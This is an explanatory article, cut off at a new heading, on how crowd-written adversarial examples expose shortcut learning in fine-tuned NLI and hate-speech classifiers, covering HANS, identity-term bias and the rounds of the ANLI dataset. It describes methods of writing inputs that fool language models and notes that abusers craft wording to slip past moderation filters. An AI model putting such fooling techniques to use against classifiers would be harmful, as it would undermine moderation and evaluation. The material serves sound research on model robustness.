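# How human-written adversarial examples expose brittleness in fine-tuned language models: natural language inference and hate-speech detection

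## The two tasks, fine-tuning, and what a test score measures

An adversarial example is an input created or altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong but people still get it right. Researchers have had people write such examples, particularly against models that judge whether one statement follows from another and models that judge whether a post is hateful. Around 2020, most of these models were pretrained language models trained further on labelled examples. They did well on the usual test sets but badly on examples people wrote to fool them. Brittleness is a sharp fall in accuracy like this one, on inputs that differ from the training data but that people still label correctly.

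### Inference and hate speech as classification

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one statement, the hypothesis, relates to a text, the premise. The hypothesis may follow from the premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction), or do neither (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the first large collection of examples, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). They showed crowd workers photo captions without the photos and asked them to write one sentence of each kind. The instructions gave the example caption "Two dogs are running through a field", for which "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

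About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs in this way. For a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label. At least three of the five votes agreed for 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced a second corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, which was collected the same way but with more varied premises. It contains 433,000 examples across ten genres of written and spoken English.

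Hate-speech detection usually has two labels, hateful and not hateful, but the definition of hate speech is less settled. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) uses the common definition, which is abuse aimed at a group characteristic such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Under this definition, calling a neighbour an idiot over a parking space is abuse but not hate speech, while calling everyone of the neighbour's religion an idiot is hate speech. Many datasets label something broader, such as "toxic" comments (rude enough to drive people out of a discussion) or abusive language in general, and researchers often train hate-speech models on a mixture of datasets.

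### How fine-tuning makes a classifier

The standard models were BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a version that Facebook trained for longer and on more text. Both are Transformers, neural networks that turn a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) into one vector per token. Each vector depends on the whole string. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights using a large amount of unlabelled text, mainly by hiding some of the tokens and training the network to predict them from the rest.

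Fine-tuning then adds a small layer on top and continues training on labelled examples of one task. BERT's input starts with a special token called CLS. For NLI the premise and the hypothesis follow it in a single string; for hate speech the post does. If $h(x)$ is the network's final vector for that first token, the added layer computes

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h(x) + b)_y$$

with one row of the matrix $W$ for each label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. Training lowers the average of $-\log p(y \mid x)$ over the labelled examples, and it changes the weights of BERT itself as well as those of the new layer. The job is short. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, needed three passes through the MNLI training set.

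That training objective depends only on the final label, so a model can lower it by using any feature of the text that helps predict the label. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) give the example of the word "not", which often appears in contradictions in the standard NLI training sets. A model could label every input containing "not" a contradiction and be right often enough that training would do little to move it towards a better method. A cue that predicts the label in one dataset without the reasoning the task is meant to require is called a shortcut, or annotation artefact.

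### Accuracy is an average over a distribution

Researchers normally test a classifier on examples held out of training. SNLI has a fixed split of 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs for tuning, and 10,000 test pairs, and no caption appears in more than one part. This guards against memorization, but the test pairs still come from the same pool of workers as the training pairs, following the same instructions and working from the same kind of caption.

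Let $P$ be the distribution over inputs $x$ and correct labels $y$ that this procedure generates. The accuracy of a classifier $f$ under $P$ is

$$\mathrm{acc}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) = y\}\big]$$

where the bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The share of right answers on $n$ test items estimates this quantity, with a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$ for a true accuracy $a$. With 10,000 items and an accuracy of 90%, that is 0.3 of a percentage point. As a measurement of $\mathrm{acc}_P$, then, an SNLI score is excellent.

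Now let $Q$ be some other distribution: news text in place of captions, say, or sentences from people who dislike the model. The same $f$ has an accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)$, which averages over different items. In general

$$|\mathrm{acc}_P(f) - \mathrm{acc}_Q(f)| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

where the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of items. If $Q$ consists of items that hardly ever occur under $P$, the distance is close to 1 and the bound is empty. Accuracy under $Q$ could be anything. McCoy, Min and Linzen call success on new examples from $P$ in-distribution generalisation and success on examples from a different source out-of-distribution generalisation.

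An invented example gives a feel for the sizes involved. Suppose a three-way NLI model gets 95% of items right when they contain a certain cue and 30%, a little worse than guessing, when they do not. On a test set where 90% of items have the cue, its accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 88.5\%$$

and on a test set where 10% have it,

$$0.1 \times 95\% + 0.9 \times 30\% = 36.5\%.$$

The model is the same in both cases. Someone who knows only the 88.5% cannot work out the 95% and 30% behind it, and a second test set with the same 90/10 mix will give 88.5% again.

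Real models scored about this high or higher. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI together got 91.3% on the SNLI test set, and a RoBERTa model got 92.6%. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026), a review of this literature, reports that models fine-tuned on such corpora generally reach human levels on held-out cases of the same kind, but that BERT lost a good deal of accuracy when the test pairs came from elsewhere. Whether the invented example resembles those models depends on how common real cues are.

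### Answering without the premise

The simplest way to find out is to give a classifier the hypothesis without the text. No one can tell whether "The pets are sitting on a couch" follows from a text they haven't seen, so the classifier should do no better than always giving the most common label, which is correct about 34% of the time on SNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran this test with fastText, a basic classifier that uses single words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly. On MNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label.

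Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural sentence encoder on ten datasets. They got 69.0% on the SNLI test set and about 55% on MNLI's development sets. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. The largest gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which workers had been asked to write hypotheses. On three of the five datasets where people had only judged existing pairs, the model defaulted to the most common label.

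So the cues come in large part from the writing. To find them, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information with each label,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

which is high when a word $w$ and a label $c$ occur together more often than chance would produce. Negations such as "nobody", "no" and "never" pointed to contradiction. So did "sleeping", a handy way to contradict any activity at all, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Generic words like "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment, and reasons and purposes to neutral. Several of these habits are already there in the example with the two dogs, which every worker had read. Length helped too: half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral. No single word was very frequent, though, so the shortcut is really a large number of weak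 ones.

To test whether stronger models use this shortcut, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an "easy" part, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and a "hard" part, which it had got wrong. They then retested three good models of the time that received both the premise and the hypothesis. The best of them scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. As in the invented example, the overall score depends on the mix of easy and hard items, though less strongly. Reversing their proportions would lower it to about 79.5%. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap supports that to some extent, but the hard part may also contain more items that are difficult or mislabelled for other reasons. The models were also evidently getting some information from the premise, since 72.7% is far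 above the zero that the hypothesis-only classifier scores on the hard part by construction.

According to *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), only five of MNLI's ten genres have training data. The "matched" test set draws on those five and the "mismatched" set on the other five. Workers wrote the hypotheses for both sets under the same instructions. The hypothesis-only classifier scored just 1.6 points lower on the mismatched set than on the matched set, so the change of genre did little to expose its reliance on shortcuts.

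### HANS and the overlap between the sentences

Some shortcuts depend on both sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses, so high word overlap is a good sign of entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that models had learned this rule, and in 2019 they built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), on which a model that relies on it must fail. HANS targets three versions of the rule, each a special case of the one before. For each version, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing yields 50%.

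| Rule | What it assumes | A pair where it fails | MNLI training pairs for / against | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made of its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
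| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause in it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

This BERT model had scored 84% on MNLI. Three older architectures did about as badly or worse on HANS. The models may have done badly because MNLI has few examples that contradict the rule, as the column of MNLI counts shows. Of the 261 that contradict lexical overlap, 133 have a negation in the premise only, so a model could label them correctly with a second shortcut.

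Some HANS sentences are odd ("The lawyer by the actor ran"), and crowd workers scored only 76% on the dataset, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists who did not know the project scored 97%. Odd wording does not seem to explain the models' errors, which were almost all in one direction, because the crowd workers erred about equally in both, scoring 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the rest.

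McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen also retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the same templates. BERT then got nearly everything on HANS right, and its MNLI score moved from 84.1% to 84.4%. The architecture could evidently represent the distinction, but training on MNLI alone had done little to make it do so. When the added data included passives that do not entail the hypothesis but left out those that do, BERT scored 0% on the missing kind, apparently because it had replaced one rule with another.

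The hundred BERT models of McCoy, Min and Linzen show directly that $\mathrm{acc}_P$ does not determine $\mathrm{acc}_Q$. All started from the same pretrained weights and were trained on the same MNLI data, differing only in the random starting weights of the added layer and the order of the training examples. On MNLI's matched development set, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs with subject and object swapped, like the doctors and the lawyer above, they ranged from 0% to 66%, a difference that no one could have predicted from their MNLI scores.

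### Identity terms and other cues in hate-speech data

Hate-speech data has different shortcuts, and the best known are the names of the groups that people abuse. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, labelled for toxicity. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in their held-out test set were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, then a comment containing the word was toxic somewhat more than half the time ($0.03 \times 0.096 / 0.005 \approx 0.58$). A classifier with little other evidence would therefore be right more often than wrong on this data if it called such a comment toxic. Early models gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man".

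The model's AUC on the ordinary test set was 0.960, which gave little sign of the fault. AUC is the probability that a random toxic comment scores above a random harmless one. To expose the fault, Dixon and colleagues made 77,000 test items by putting a range of identity terms into harmless and toxic sentence templates, and compared error rates between terms. They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to balance the worst-affected terms. The total spread in false-positive rates between terms fell by 29%, while the ordinary AUC was almost unchanged at 0.959. Adding the same number of random passages did not help.

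Their models were small convolutional networks without BERT-style pretraining. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, found the same fault in fine-tuned BERT. They trained it on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and tested it on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention at least one of 25 group identifiers. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech outside quotations. BERT's accuracy was 77.8%, so it flagged more than a fifth of the articles as hateful. News prose differs from Gab posts in many ways, and some of those errors might have nothing to do with the identifiers. But deleting the 25 words from the data raised accuracy on the articles to 89.8%. It also lowered F1 on Gab posts, a score that combines precision and recall, from 67.9 to 63.4, because a model has to notice a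 group to recognise an attack on it. A second BERT, trained on sentences from a white-supremacist forum, reached 92.3% accuracy on news articles, so the size of the problem varies with the training data.

Vidgen and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, report that many models similarly treat a slur as hateful however the writer uses it. These models mislabel posts by people who quote a slur to object to it, and by members of the targeted group who have reclaimed it.

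Some cues have nothing to do with groups. Abuse is rare in a random sample (by one estimate between 0.1% and 3% of tweets), so people who build datasets usually search for it, and the way they search affects what the dataset contains. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a widely used Twitter dataset whose sexist tweets were often about women as football commentators. They trained fastText on it and tested the classifier on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% as abusive, but on inspection at most 5% were. Two accounts had written over 70% of the dataset's sexist tweets and a single account 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could also score better by recognising an author's style. Training on this dataset gave a macro F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) of 80.5 when the classifier was tested within it, but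 between 53.0 and 61.7 on five other abuse datasets.

### Testing beyond the split

Wiegand and colleagues tested models on other researchers' datasets, which changes the distribution of the test data but is not designed to find errors. Other methods are, and they differ in who makes the test items and when.

A program can make adversarial examples by replacing words in existing items with near-synonyms or changing a few characters, assuming that the correct label stays the same. More aggressive versions keep trying changes until the model's prediction flips. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen mention a milder case, in which Aakanksha Naik and colleagues appended "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which reduces their overlap with the premise without changing the label. Such tests take little effort to make and can be any size, but the altered sentences stay close to the originals, and someone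 has to read them to find out how many labels have changed.

Researchers can also write the cases in advance, as with HANS, the identity templates of Dixon and colleagues, and later HateCheck, a set of short test posts for hate-speech classifiers. Every model is then tested on the same items, and a failure points to the specific weakness an item was written to test. But researchers can only test for weaknesses they think of. They built HANS, for example, because they already suspected that models relied on the overlap rule.

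People can also attack a live model. In the work of Nie and colleagues on NLI and of Vidgen and colleagues on hate speech, annotators typed in an example, saw the model's prediction, and used what they learned to write the next one. Other people checked the labels. An annotator who finds a strange error this way can follow it up immediately, without a theory of why it happens. But the examples depend on which model the annotators were trying to fool and how long they kept trying, so the failure rate on them doesn't estimate how often the model errs on ordinary text.

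## Adversarial NLI: three rounds of writing hypotheses that fool the model

In 2019 Nie and colleagues paid crowd workers to try to fool live NLI models, and the examples became a dataset called Adversarial NLI, or ANLI. They started the project partly because older datasets contained shortcuts and partly because models quickly caught up with new tests. Models had reached human-level scores on GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks, less than a year after its release (Meta AI, 2020). Nie and colleagues wanted a test that would get harder as models improved. People would look for a model's errors, a new model would train on what they found, and people would then try to fool the new model.

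### One attempt from start to finish

A worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, saw a target label and a short passage that served as the premise (Nie and colleagues call it the "context"). The instructions described the three labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither, given the passage. The worker then had to write a hypothesis that fit the target label but that the model would label differently.

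After each submission, the worker saw the probability that the model gave to each label. If the model had chosen the intended label, the worker could write another hypothesis for the same passage and label, up to five in round 1 and up to ten in the later rounds. If a change of wording lowered the model's confidence in that label from, say, 95% to 60%, the worker knew to try more changes of that kind.

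If the model chose a different label, the writer briefly explained why it might have gone wrong, and two other workers checked the example. If both agreed with the writer, it counted as a verified error. If only one did, a third worker broke the tie. If the checkers agreed on a different label, that label replaced the writer's. If they could not agree on any label, Nie and colleagues threw the example out. Writers earned a bonus only for confirmed errors, so they had little reason to fool the model with a wrong label.

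In one published example from round 2, a Wikipedia passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The worker, asked to write a contradiction, wrote that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. The model labelled this an entailment. One checker chose contradiction, another chose neutral, and a third broke the tie by choosing contradiction.

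The worker explained only that the passage excludes ranged combat. The model may well have missed this because it relied on word overlap, the rule that HANS tests. Almost every word of the hypothesis is in the passage, which mentions ranged weapons only to distinguish them from melee weapons. But this is a guess from a single case, and nobody tested it with variants of the sentence. The neutral vote was also understandable, because the label depends on assuming that the passage gives all the uses of a melee weapon. A linguist who later annotated the example recorded that assumption.

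### The target models and their successors

The target model in round 1 was the large version of BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI. For round 2, Nie and colleagues switched to the stronger RoBERTa and added the round 1 examples to the training data, along with FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose claims and evidence they used as hypotheses and premises. For round 3, they added the round 2 examples.

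| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models |
| Its training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
| Source of premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides, an older entailment dataset |
| Training / development / test examples | 16,946 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 45,460 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 100,459 / 1,200 / 1,200 |
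| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Verified model error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |

For rounds 2 and 3, Nie and colleagues trained several RoBERTa models with the same data and settings but different random seeds, and picked one at random for each try. They did this because a worker who faces a single model can find a quirk in it and exploit it repeatedly. With random selection, a trick that worked on only one of the models would fail most of the time.

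Mor Geva and colleagues showed in 2019 that models can pick up the habits of the individual people who write their training data. Nie and colleagues therefore used everything written by certain workers only for testing. A model can't do well on those examples by recognising a familiar style.

After each round, the researchers put only verified model errors in the development and test sets. The test sets have equal numbers of each label, so guessing yields 33% accuracy. Everything else went into the training set, which consists mostly of unchecked hypotheses that had failed to fool the model. Round 2 produced about 3,800 verified errors, of which 2,000 went into the development and test sets. That leaves roughly 1,800 among the 45,460 training examples, or 4%.

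The models became harder to fool. Workers needed an average of 3.4 tries per verified error in round 1 and 6.4 in round 2. The error rate rose slightly in round 3, which added new kinds of text, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell again, to 6.92%. Nie and colleagues note that this comparison assumes the workers were equally good and the passages equally difficult in each round. Workers also got more tries from round 2 on, and their pay went up each round.

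In round 2, the checkers confirmed just under half of the model's apparent errors. In the rest, they did not support the writer's label, so without this check the project would have counted many human mistakes as model errors.

Annotators agreed well on the examples that were kept. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.74, 0.67 and 0.68 on the three test sets, compared with 0.70 for SNLI. The ANLI figures are somewhat inflated because the most disputed examples had already been removed. Still, the labels seem reliable enough that label noise cannot explain most of the results that follow.

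### The gap

RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored above 90% on both datasets, but only 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% on the three ANLI test sets. The table gives the accuracy of this model and several others, including XLNet, a pretrained Transformer that was not a target in any round. The MNLI column shows accuracy on the matched development set.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
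|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (round 1 target) | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa (round 2 target) | + FEVER, round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa (round 3 target) | + FEVER, rounds 1–2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa | All | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| BERT | All | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
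| XLNet | All | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 | 89.6 |

Training on all the data, including all three rounds of ANLI, raised RoBERTa's scores on those rounds to 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) reran the released version of that model in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* and came within three points of the published scores on every round.

ANLI's passages also differ from those in the older datasets. Nearly all of them have more than twenty words, compared with only 14% of SNLI's photo captions. Workers did not write non-adversarial hypotheses for the same passages, so there is no direct way to tell how much of the gap comes from the passages alone. Adding FEVER, which is based on Wikipedia, raised RoBERTa's score on round 1 from 47.6% to 54.0%, so unfamiliar text may explain a little of the gap in that round. Adding it made almost no difference on rounds 2 and 3.

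### Why a model can err on 8% of submissions and score 19%

A larger part of the gap comes from how Nie and colleagues chose the test items. In round 2, only 8.07% of submissions were verified model errors, yet the target model scored just 19.3% on that round's test set.

The two percentages cover different sets of examples. Workers submitted about 47,000 hypotheses in round 2, and the target model chose the writer's intended label for 83.4% of them. All 1,000 test items came from the roughly 3,800 verified errors, so none of the hypotheses in that 83.4% could be included. If Nie and colleagues had drawn the test set at random from all the submissions and used the writers' labels, the same model would have scored about 83%.

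Round 1 targeted a single BERT model, so every item in the test set is one that BERT got wrong, and its score of 0.0% was guaranteed. Bowman (2021) points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that if a model makes any errors, people can build a test set on which it scores zero. A model that erred once in a million tries would also score 0.0% if the workers kept trying long enough.

The targets in rounds 2 and 3 could score above zero because an item only had to fool the one model that the system picked for that try. The other models might get it right. For a submission $z$, let $q(z)$ be the share of the models that get it wrong. A random pick then errs on $z$ with probability $q(z)$, so submissions enter the pool of errors in proportion to $q(z)$. If someone later tests a randomly chosen model on that pool, its expected accuracy is

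$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(z)\,(1-q(z))]}{\mathbb{E}[q(z)]} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(z)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[q(z)]}.$$

If all the models make the same errors, $q(z)$ is always 0 or 1 and the accuracy is zero. At the other extreme, if every submission fools 8% of the models, the accuracy is 92%, because a submission that fools one model rarely fools another.

The actual score of 19.3% is much closer to the first case. It implies that when a randomly picked model got an item wrong, a second random pick also got it wrong about 81% of the time. The second pick is sometimes the same model, so the overlap between different models is a little lower, about 76% if there were five models. This simplified estimate ignores the balancing of labels and the test-only workers, but it supports Nie and colleagues' conclusion that workers had found weaknesses of this kind of model rather than quirks of a single network.

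The 8.07% is the share of attempts in which these workers, with this pay and these passages, wrote an example that fooled the model and that the checkers accepted. It is the best measure here of how hard the model was to fool. The 19.3% mostly reflects how many errors the RoBERTa models had in common. RoBERTa's later score of 48.9%, after training on all the data, shows how many of the same errors a successor avoids.

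A model can also score below 33% without having learned the task backwards, because the test set leaves out examples that the model, or a closely related one, got right.

Bowman found a paper that misread these scores, citing them as evidence that language models ignore negation without mentioning that the test set is adversarial. Bowman calls absolute scores on such test sets meaningless as measures of what a model can do. That is right for the target models but seems too strong for others, because the items were not selected to fool them. RoBERTa was not the target in round 1, but it still failed on more than half of the items that BERT got wrong. XLNet had the highest scores on rounds 2 and 3 and still missed about half of the items, even after training on ANLI. The errors were widely shared, although this kind of test lowers scores most for models in the target's own family, as Phang,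 Chen and colleagues (2021) found with a wider range of models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*.

### Can a model still do without the premise?

Nie and colleagues checked whether the new data had shortcuts of its own by training RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone and comparing it with the version that received both premise and hypothesis.

| Training data and input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
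|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, both texts | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| All data, hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| SNLI and MNLI, hypothesis only | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 |

A hypothesis-only model that had learned the shortcuts in SNLI and MNLI scored no better than chance on any round of ANLI. When its training included ANLI, it reached between 43% and 50%, so ANLI's hypotheses also contain cues, though they are weaker than those in SNLI and MNLI, and weakest in round 3. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found the same with a much simpler classifier that uses only single words and pairs of words. It scored 42.0% to 43.1% on the three rounds, compared with 54.3% on MNLI.

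Seeing the premise as well as the hypothesis raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 24 points in round 1, but by only 2.6 points in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. With 1,000 test items, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gains in rounds 2 and 3 could easily be chance.

Nie and colleagues considered two explanations: the test items might be very hard, or the training data might be poor. To rule out poor data, they trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone, about 163,000 examples. It scored 86.3% on MNLI, about the same as BERT trained on the 943,000 examples of SNLI and MNLI. They concluded that the test items were so hard that the best models did no better than guessing from the hypothesis alone.

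The way the test items were chosen helps explain this. The target models in rounds 2 and 3 were RoBERTa models that read the premise, and any example they answered correctly was kept out of the test set. The remaining examples were ones where RoBERTa's use of the premise had failed, so it is not very surprising that another RoBERTa model gained little from the premise on them. The full model may still have used the premise despite the equal scores, since two models can have the same accuracy while getting different items right.

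Some evidence suggests that ANLI scores depend more on the content of the sentences than MNLI scores do. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted all the nouns from the test sets. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 83.7% to 69.8%, which is still high for sentences that often make no sense. RoBERTa's accuracy on ANLI fell much further, from 73.8% to 43.7% in round 1, and to 36.0% and 32.4% in rounds 2 and 3, which is close to chance. Shuffling the words also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy to between 34% and 36% in every round.

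But when they deleted the nouns from the training data instead and left the test sets unchanged, RoBERTa still scored 57.6% on round 1. The model can evidently learn something useful from this data even when the training sentences don't make sense.

### What kinds of inference fooled the models

Nie and colleagues had an expert sort 500 development examples from each round by the kind of inference they require. The share of round 3 examples that require numerical reasoning is 10% in their table but 17% in their text. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2022) report 20.3% in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, for which a linguist spent several hundred hours annotating all 3,200 development examples. The linguist tagged a type of inference only if a person would need it to reach the label, and an example could have several tags.

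| Type of inference | What it includes | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Dates, ages, counting, order | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic | Word meanings, negation, "and" and "or", comparisons, cause and effect | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference | Working out whom or what a name or pronoun refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky | Rearranged sentences, implied meanings, wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
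| Reasoning | Facts from outside the passage, judgements of plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

The drop in numerical examples seems to be partly a success for the method. Workers found that numbers fooled the model, and its successors, trained on those examples, seem to have become harder to fool this way. On the numerical examples from round 2, the round 3 target model gave the right label an average probability of 0.50, higher than for any other type.

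But most of the drop in numerical examples probably came from the change in source texts. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and 39.7% of the examples based on Wikipedia were numerical, compared with 17.2% for news and 3.5% for fiction. The share of numerical examples hardly changed between rounds 1 and 2, which both used only Wikipedia, then fell by almost half when round 3 added other sources.

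These percentages also cover only the hypotheses that fooled the model, so they are not error rates. Working out how often numerical hypotheses fooled it would require knowing how many the workers tried in all, and nobody has categorized the failed attempts. Workers may simply have tried numbers first when a passage was full of dates.

Williams and colleagues also measured which types of example remained difficult after training. They tested five newer models, each trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all of ANLI. The best overall was ALBERT-XXLarge, a variant of BERT. It gave the right label an average probability of 0.64 on numerical examples and 0.56 on tricky ones, with the other types in between. Some common kinds of example were still hard for these models, including those that depend on outside facts, negation or word order.

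Assigning the categories is partly a matter of judgement. A second expert tagged 300 of the examples, and the two experts agreed 89% of the time on whether an example was numerical but only 59% of the time on whether it needed reasoning. Two people tagging at random would agree about half the time. Reasoning is the largest category in every round, but its figures are the least reliable in the table.

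Labels that depend on outside facts can also go out of date. One passage describes a 2004 horror film, *Toolbox Murders*, as a remake of a 1978 film with the same title. The hypothesis, that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 years old and 15 years old, was an entailment when a worker wrote it in 2019. It is now false but is still labeled an entailment. Such cases are rare, and the linguist disagreed with the official label for only 2% to 3% of examples in each round.

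### What training on ANLI changed

Training on ANLI did not lower RoBERTa's scores on the older tests. It scored 92.6% on SNLI with or without the new data, and its MNLI score rose from 90.8% to 91.0%. BERT's scores fell slightly, from 91.3% to 90.4% on SNLI and from 86.7% to 86.0% on MNLI.

The gain on ANLI did not require a larger training set. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MNLI data with the same amount of ANLI data, RoBERTa's accuracy on the round 1 development set rose from 48.0% to 73.3%, and its scores on SNLI and MNLI stayed within 0.1 of a point. They also found that verified errors were much more useful for training than the same number of unchecked examples. In the later rounds, training on unchecked examples alone left the model's accuracy at chance. The verified errors, about 4% of the round 2 training set, may therefore account for much of the benefit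 of training on that set.

Adding ANLI to the training data helped on only some of the difficult tests that other researchers had built. Nie and colleagues used the stress tests of Aakanksha Naik and colleagues, each of which targets one known weakness, and first tuned their models on the development data for each test. With ANLI added, RoBERTa improved from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms. Its scores barely changed on negation (61.9% to 62.2%) and word overlap (67.9% to 67.4%), although Nie and colleagues write that ANLI seems particularly useful for those tests too. The score on SNLI's "hard" part, which contains the items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, rose by 0.2 points.

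This fits with what the workers had written. About 40% of the examples in the first two rounds involved numbers, and the model improved most on numbers. The word-overlap test appends the phrase "and true is true", which a person trying to fool a model with sensible sentences about a Wikipedia passage would not think to write.

The examples by test-only workers help check whether models rely on the writers' styles. RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 53.7% on the three ANLI test sets combined and 49.7% on the part by those workers. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible and conclude that their models do not rely too much on the writers' styles. But before training on ANLI, RoBERTa scored about the same on both, with 31.1% overall and 31.4% on the test-only part. Training raised its score by 22.6 points overall and 18.3 points on examples by workers whose writing it had never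 seen. About four fifths of the improvement therefore carried over to new writers, and some of the rest may well come from the model recognising familiar writers.

People can always add another round against a newer model, which is why Meta AI's announcement called the task "impossible to saturate". That may be true of the method, but newer models can still improve on the three existing test sets. In 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose language model not specially trained for the task, averaged 75.2% on them.

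## Four rounds of tricking a hate-speech classifier

People who post abuse already look for wording that gets past filters, so a moderation model receives adversarial examples in ordinary use, which an NLI model seldom does. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues had crowd workers attack a filter for offensive messages over several rounds in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), which appeared shortly before ANLI. A year later, Vidgen and colleagues did the same for hate speech on a larger scale, with trained annotators instead of crowd workers.

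### Breaking a filter for offensive messages

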